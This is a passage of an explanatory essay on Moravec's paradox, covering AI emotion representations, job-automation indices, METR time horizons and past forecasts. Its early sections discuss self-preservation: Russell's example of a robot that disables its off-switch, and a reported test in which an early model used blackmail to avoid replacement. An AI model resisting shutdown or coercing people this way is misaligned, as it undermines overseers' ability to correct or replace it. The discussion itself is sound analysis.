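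This resembles the experiment in which light made male mice attack, because in both cases researchers switched on an internal state and the behaviour followed. The artificial patterns also have several properties that Anderson and Adolphs required of an emotion. They vary in strength, they are positive or negative, and many different situations can trigger them.

It is doubtful that the model's emotion patterns persist. The researchers found that they mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, and that emotion may belong to a character in a story. A fly that has seen four shadows stays away from its food after the shadows have gone. Claude can return to an earlier frightening passage because the text is still available to it, but that is different from a state that lasts by itself. The researchers called the patterns functional emotions and said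 the patterns do not show that the model feels anything.

These patterns also arose differently from fear in animals. Claude has no body temperature or blood chemistry to keep within safe limits. It most likely learned the patterns because predicting what a desperate character will do next requires some representation of desperation, and later training turned the same machinery into an assistant with a character of its own.

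### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that people who fear an AI takeover often confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and rule, which many animals seem to have because evolution happened to combine the two. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival and built it into even very simple nervous systems. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they can be intelligent without a survival instinct.

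Zador and LeCun thought that dominance was more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence, and their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes belong to the same intelligent species, so intelligence alone cannot explain the difference.

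The argument is convincing about where animals got their drives but weaker as a forecast, because natural selection need not be the only source of behaviour that looks like a drive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 point, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 on average and disabling it is worth 1. The robot will therefore disable the switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a bare goal without safeguards.

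Training could also introduce such behaviour without anyone choosing it. People often write about wanting to stay alive, keep their jobs and get even, and a model that learns to predict this writing learns how such people act. The blackmail experiment fits this explanation, since the model behaved as a desperate employee in a thriller might. Reinforcement learning is another possible source, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If avoiding interruption helped a system finish its tasks, training could strengthen that tendency, much as natural selection strengthens a useful instinct.

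The evidence for these replies is still limited. Researchers designed a scenario to put an early version of one model under pressure, and in a minority of runs it used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model had not evolved, so this refutes the idea that only natural selection can produce such behaviour. It does not show that the model has a lasting urge to survive that operates across situations, as hunger or fear does in a mouse.

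### Early in evolution, late or absent in AI

Animals fled from danger for hundreds of millions of years before humans could talk about fear, and humans began proving theorems only very recently. Language models acquired these abilities in a different order. They learned to talk about fear while learning to talk about everything else, and as a by-product they formed representations that make them act as a frightened or desperate person might. Nothing in their training required a defensive response like an animal's.

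Abilities that were easy for evolution to produce therefore did not necessarily appear early in AI. They may still be easy to build, as the robots that hurried away from obstacles suggest, but engineers had little reason to build avoidance behaviour into a chatbot. The order in which models acquired their abilities depended heavily on what people had written down and what developers wanted the models to do. Perception, an intermediate case, evolved long ago but appeared in AI after the first theorem provers, and it improved enormously once people had put billions of pictures online.

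## Does the paradox predict what AI does next? Task samples and past forecasts

Moravec described a pattern in what machines had already learned to do. People now often use it to forecast that AI will soon learn the mental work that people find hard, and will take much longer to learn what any toddler can do. This rule would be useful if it worked, because AI researchers have few other forecasting rules and a poor record of predicting which abilities come next.

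### Two missing boxes

Nobody has tested the rule on a fair sample of tasks. A proper test would list tasks of every kind, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. The usual examples come from AI research, where researchers choose tasks that interest them.

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of a photograph or playing perfect noughts and crosses, rarely attract attention. Tasks that are hard for both, such as picking next year's hit songs or predicting share prices, attract little serious research because hardly anyone makes progress on them. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as football, which children play easily and robots play badly, and searching billions of web pages, which no person could do. These examples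 fit the paradox only because the tasks that don't fit it have been left out.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 400 tasks are spread evenly over four boxes, and researchers discuss only a tenth of those in the two boxes for tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 discussed | 100 tasks, all discussed |
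| Hard for people | 100 tasks, all discussed | 100 tasks, 10 discussed |

Across all 400 tasks, machines find half of the tasks easy, whether those tasks are easy or hard for humans. The correlation is therefore zero, and human difficulty is no help in forecasting machine difficulty. Among the 220 tasks that researchers discuss, the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) ÷ (110 × 110), or about −0.82. If researchers dropped the two boxes where humans and machines agree, their selection would produce a correlation of −1.

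Selecting which tasks to discuss can even reverse a real correlation. If 150 tasks were easy for both people and machines, 150 were hard for both, 50 were easy only for people and 50 were easy only for machines, the correlation between human and machine difficulty would be +0.5. If a discussion covered only a tenth of the tasks in each of the two larger groups but all of those in the smaller ones, the correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.54.

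So a list of striking examples cannot show that tasks harder for people are generally easier for machines. But Moravec's 1988 sentence doesn't depend on such a list. He compared checkers and intelligence tests with perception and mobility, and adding noughts and crosses would not change that comparison. Researchers in the 1960s also started work on both theorems and toy blocks before they knew which would be harder, so they could not have chosen them to fit the pattern. The objection is much more damaging to Pinker's slogan, which covers hard and easy problems in general.

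Erdil wrote that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. He did not claim an inverse relation either. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so he would expect the same tasks to be hard for both if natural selection had not refined some human skills so much more than others.

In January 2026, critics of the paradox could also argue that reasoning had never been easy for AI. Early programs reasoned well only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and AI could not yet replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research. The first point still holds, but the second is now much weaker for research. AI systems have since solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated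 "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so open-ended research is only partly automated.

### Scoring American jobs

Researchers can avoid relying on their favourite examples by using a list of tasks that somebody else drew up. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database divides more than 900 occupations into over 19,000 tasks. Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics used it to build the index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*.

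Schaal asked three AI models to give each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

- *Variation between people*: Drawing blood scores 0 because trained staff do it about equally well. Developing a trading algorithm scores 2 because results differ enormously.
- *Data*: Debugging software scores 2 because the web is full of examples. Adjusting a machine by feel and sound scores 0.
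- *Tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people cannot easily put into words: Copying paper forms into a spreadsheet scores 2 because it needs very little.
- *Algorithmic efficiency*: Repairing plumbing scores 0 because human brains have a large advantage at physical work.

A task's score is the average of the four, and tasks central to an occupation count double. Suppose an occupation has a central task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.5, and a minor task that averages 0.75. The occupation's score is then (2 × 1.5 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 1.25.

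Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the most exposed occupations, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were among the least. Among broader occupational groups, management, science and engineering scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction scored lowest. Exposure tended to rise with pay.

Schaal's index seems to show the paradox across a whole economy partly because he built that result in. He instructed the models to give tasks with a lot of physical manipulation 0 for efficiency, using plumbing as the example, so the index could not independently show that plumbers are hard to replace. He also counted its agreement with Erdil's predictions as support, although he had based the index on Erdil's theory.

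The main outside check on Schaal's scores is their correlation of 0.72 with an index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which estimates where language models could save workers time. That index has a correlation of just over 0.7 with how people actually use Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even given both results, the correlation between Schaal's scores and real use could be as low as about 0.01. Nobody has yet checked whether employers went on to automate the tasks with high scores.

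The results also give little support to variation between people, the component that stands in for evolution. Schaal compared each component with several older indices at once. With the other indices held constant, a one-point rise in Eloundou's measure went with rises of 1.06 points in the efficiency score and 0.74 in the data score, but only 0.18 in the variation score.

A deeper problem with variation is that it can come from luck. Some traders make fortunes and others lose them, so trading gets the highest score for variation, but share prices are a standard example of something that both people and machines predict badly. Erdil treated the gap between the best performers and the median as one signal among many, and proposed measuring it at equal training time, which controls for practice but not for luck.

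A newer index produces a similar ranking using a different method. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a mistake could cause. Data scientists scored about 0.70 for automation, while physical trades in unpredictable settings and high-stakes care work scored very low. The formula again explains part of this result, because it automatically gives zero to any activity in which a failure could injure or kill someone, however capable the machine. The index is therefore better evidence of which jobs firms would risk automating than of which skills are hard for machines.

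### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to actual performance. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length means the time a human professional needs, not the time the model takes.

METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. On its software tasks, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

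Software tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI, which fits poorly with the slogan that hard things are easy for machines. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Above 30 minutes, it rose steadily with human time.

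If the paradox holds, it must therefore describe differences between kinds of task, not within one kind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared kinds of task using nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and data on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its ordinary screens and web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put these skills about two years behind. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

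This order fits the paradox well. In one benchmark of computer use, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even where the model had planned the steps correctly. This resembles Moravec's example of a computer that played chess at grandmaster level but could not move its own pieces. But horizons were also short on a benchmark that gave models the page as text, so inaccurate clicks can't fully explain them.

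Video fits the paradox less well, because one model has done well at following events on screen, which draws on a skill that evolved long ago. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR could not turn these results into a time horizon, because a longer video does not necessarily make a question harder.

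METR acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. Benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on them. People may also build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress, so the sampling problem applies here too. The driving data came from Tesla owners who recorded how far their cars went before the driver had to take over, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

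Software horizons have since become too long for the test to measure reliably. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next model had reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The pace of improvement is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor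 of 2.3.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

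Neither task involves a body, and both use abilities that evolved very recently. The paradox therefore gives no reason to expect AI to be worse at them than at mathematics.

### Forecasts with dates

Past predictions offer another kind of test, because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the outcome.

Herbert Simon, who had written the Logic Theorist with Newell, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it, and by late 2026 they still could not do all of it. Knowing the paradox would have given Simon reason to expect physical work to take much longer. But he was also far too optimistic about intellectual work, since machines did not do research mathematics in 1985 either, and the paradox would not have corrected that mistake.

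In 1994, Pinker used the paradox to predict that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. He was right about gardeners and cooks. Robot mowers cut lawns but don't prune roses, and robots still cannot cook reliably in unfamiliar kitchens. Receptionists look less safe, because much of their work is answering questions and booking appointments, which language models can do. His prediction about the threatened jobs was premature at best. It took almost thirty years for language models to be able to do much of a stock analyst's job, and people still sit on parole boards.

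Moravec's 1998 picture of AI as water rising over a landscape of human abilities has been broadly right. The water covered chess long before it reached hand-eye coordination, which is still mostly above water. But he gave each ability a single height, when tasks within an ability can differ widely in difficulty. He put theorem-proving in the foothills, yet famous open problems stayed out of reach until 2026, six years after Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public. He put social interaction among the peaks, but machines could hold a fluent written conversation well before they could tidy a room. His deadline of about 2048 for the water to cover the highest peaks has not yet arrived.

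The paradox got the order right for object recognition but was a poor guide to timing. Recognition was a favourite example of the paradox for decades, because any child could pick out a cat and no computer could. Erdil noted that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network trained with graphics processors on more than a million labelled photographs beat every rival in the main recognition contest by a wide margin, and progress was rapid from then on. Anyone who used the paradox in 2011 to predict that recognition would stay out of reach for another generation would have been wrong within a year or two. Most of the ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, so even an expert who knew the theory could easily have failed to foresee it.

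Erdil's December 2024 list is the most specific forecast based on the paradox. He expected AI to at least partly automate four kinds of work relatively early, and to take longer to automate jobs that need dexterity.

| Work | Forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and research, including AI research | Early | Right so far: AI solves open problems and speeds up AI research, under human direction |
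| Software engineering | Early | Right so far, though agents still fail at some difficult programming |
| Writing, music and digital art | Early | Right, but programs could already produce all three in 2024 |
| High-level management | Early in parts, with people keeping the roles | Unclear |
| Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Later | Right so far, after only two years |

The evidence is strongest for AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his co-authors had not expected this speed-up so soon, and all now thought that AI research would probably become fully automated in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

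But progress within research and software is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports tests at OpenAI in which agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference code, which runs a finished model. All of this work is recent, abstract and done at a keyboard, so neither evolution nor dexterity can explain such a large difference.

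Erdil expected AI to make executives more productive rather than replace them, partly for social and legal reasons. OpenAI's staff direct large numbers of agents, but this is little evidence of how well AI could run a company. The physical jobs are easier to judge. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) lists heart surgery among the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and a robot that fails at most attempts to tidy toys is not ready to do plumbing.

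The list has held up well, but it was not a hard test of the paradox. In December 2024, language models already wrote useful code and robots were clumsy. Anyone who assumed that AI would keep improving fastest where it was already strongest would have produced much the same list.

### What predicts better

At least five other things could explain which abilities machines acquire first: how much data exists, whether a program can check the answers, whether machines can practise easily in simulation, how closed the setting is, and what researchers choose to work on. When these factors predict the same result as the paradox, the record can't show which explanation is right. Plumbing, for example, is an old kind of handiwork, so the paradox predicts it will be hard to automate, but it also has little training data, poor simulators and a different layout at each job. Testing the paradox requires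 cases where it and the other explanations predict different results.

| Abilities compared | Order the paradox implies | What machines did first | What else predicts this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theorems, or crossing a cluttered room | Theorems | Theorems | Closed setting, checkable answers |
| Running, or turning a sock inside out | Neither | Running | Cheap simulation |
| Driving, or tidying toys | Neither | Driving | Data, cheap simulation |
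| Labelling photographs, or designing useful AI tests | AI tests | Photographs | Data, checkable answers |
| Fluent essays, or research mathematics | Mathematics | Essays | Data |
| Beating the best players at chess, or at Go | Neither | Chess, by 19 years | None of the five |

These comparisons aren't a random sample, so the sampling objection applies to them too. They show that the paradox can fail where another predictor works, but not how often this happens.

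**Data** has the best record. It explains why object recognition improved quickly once people had put millions of labelled pictures online, and why language models wrote good essays before they did good mathematics. It also fits the weakness of robot hands, since language models have 120,000 times as much data as robots, according to an estimate Li cites. But it fails for games, since AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

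That success depended on checkable answers and fast simulation. A chess program can play millions of games and have each one scored within seconds, but there is no comparable way to score millions of legal arguments. The same difference may explain why models prove theorems better than they design tests of AI. Checkability is a poor predictor for essays, though, because models learned to write them when no program could score them reliably. It seems to matter most for making a system excellent after imitation has made it competent. This would fit the order in which language models improved, with fluent prose first and difficult mathematics later.

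The best explanation for why robots' legs improved faster than their hands is that walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, but this explains little about abilities that need no physical practice, such as writing.

Whether a setting is closed matters for work on computers as well as for physical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's tasks with data on agents doing real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on earlier conversations, half-documented code and what a colleague meant. But a closed setting is not enough by itself, since robots fold towels slowly even in well-organised laundries, and it is not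 always necessary, since driverless cars cope with busy streets.

Li goes further and argues that the most important boundary lies within computer work, rather than between digital and physical tasks. An oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer may read the same scans as a program, but the doctor also has to judge what the patient really wants while the family disagree about how aggressive the treatment should be. Li thinks more data would not settle this, because the people involved disagree about what the situation means. A named doctor must also take responsibility for the decision.

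This directly challenges the paradox, which gives no reason to expect AI to find desk work difficult. However, Li's case rests on social theory rather than experiments, and it combines a claim about what AI is allowed to do with one about what it can do. A law that requires a doctor's signature limits what hospitals may hand over to a machine, even if the machine would make the better decision. The same applies to Pinker's parole boards. Whether AI can judge what a frightened patient wants is a question of ability, which researchers could test.

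Researchers' choice of problems clearly affects the order too. Chess programs got special chips because companies wanted publicity, and a Chinese phone maker lengthened its robot's legs before a race. But researchers worked on computer vision for decades before it became reliable, so something other than neglect must have made it hard. This counts against some critics' claim that the paradox describes only the interests of the AI community. Researchers' choices are also a poor basis for forecasts, because researchers tend to choose problems they already expect to be able to solve.

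None of the five explains why computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016. Both games have fixed rules, automatic scoring and perfect simulators, and both are too recent for natural selection to have adapted people to them. METR attributed the delay to the much larger number of possible positions in Go, so even for closed games, a forecaster needs to know something about the particular game.

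The paradox may have worked as well as it has because it roughly tracks where data is missing. People never wrote down how to balance or grip, but they had to put mathematics and law into words to teach them, which left a record that machines could learn from. If missing data is the real obstacle, an old skill should stop being hard once somebody finds a cheap way to record it, as happened with photographs. Recordings from the sensor gloves that volunteers now wear while doing chores for the robot maker Sunday could test this. If millions of hours of such recordings still leave robots clumsy with unfamiliar objects, the long-optimisation argument will be much stronger than it is now.
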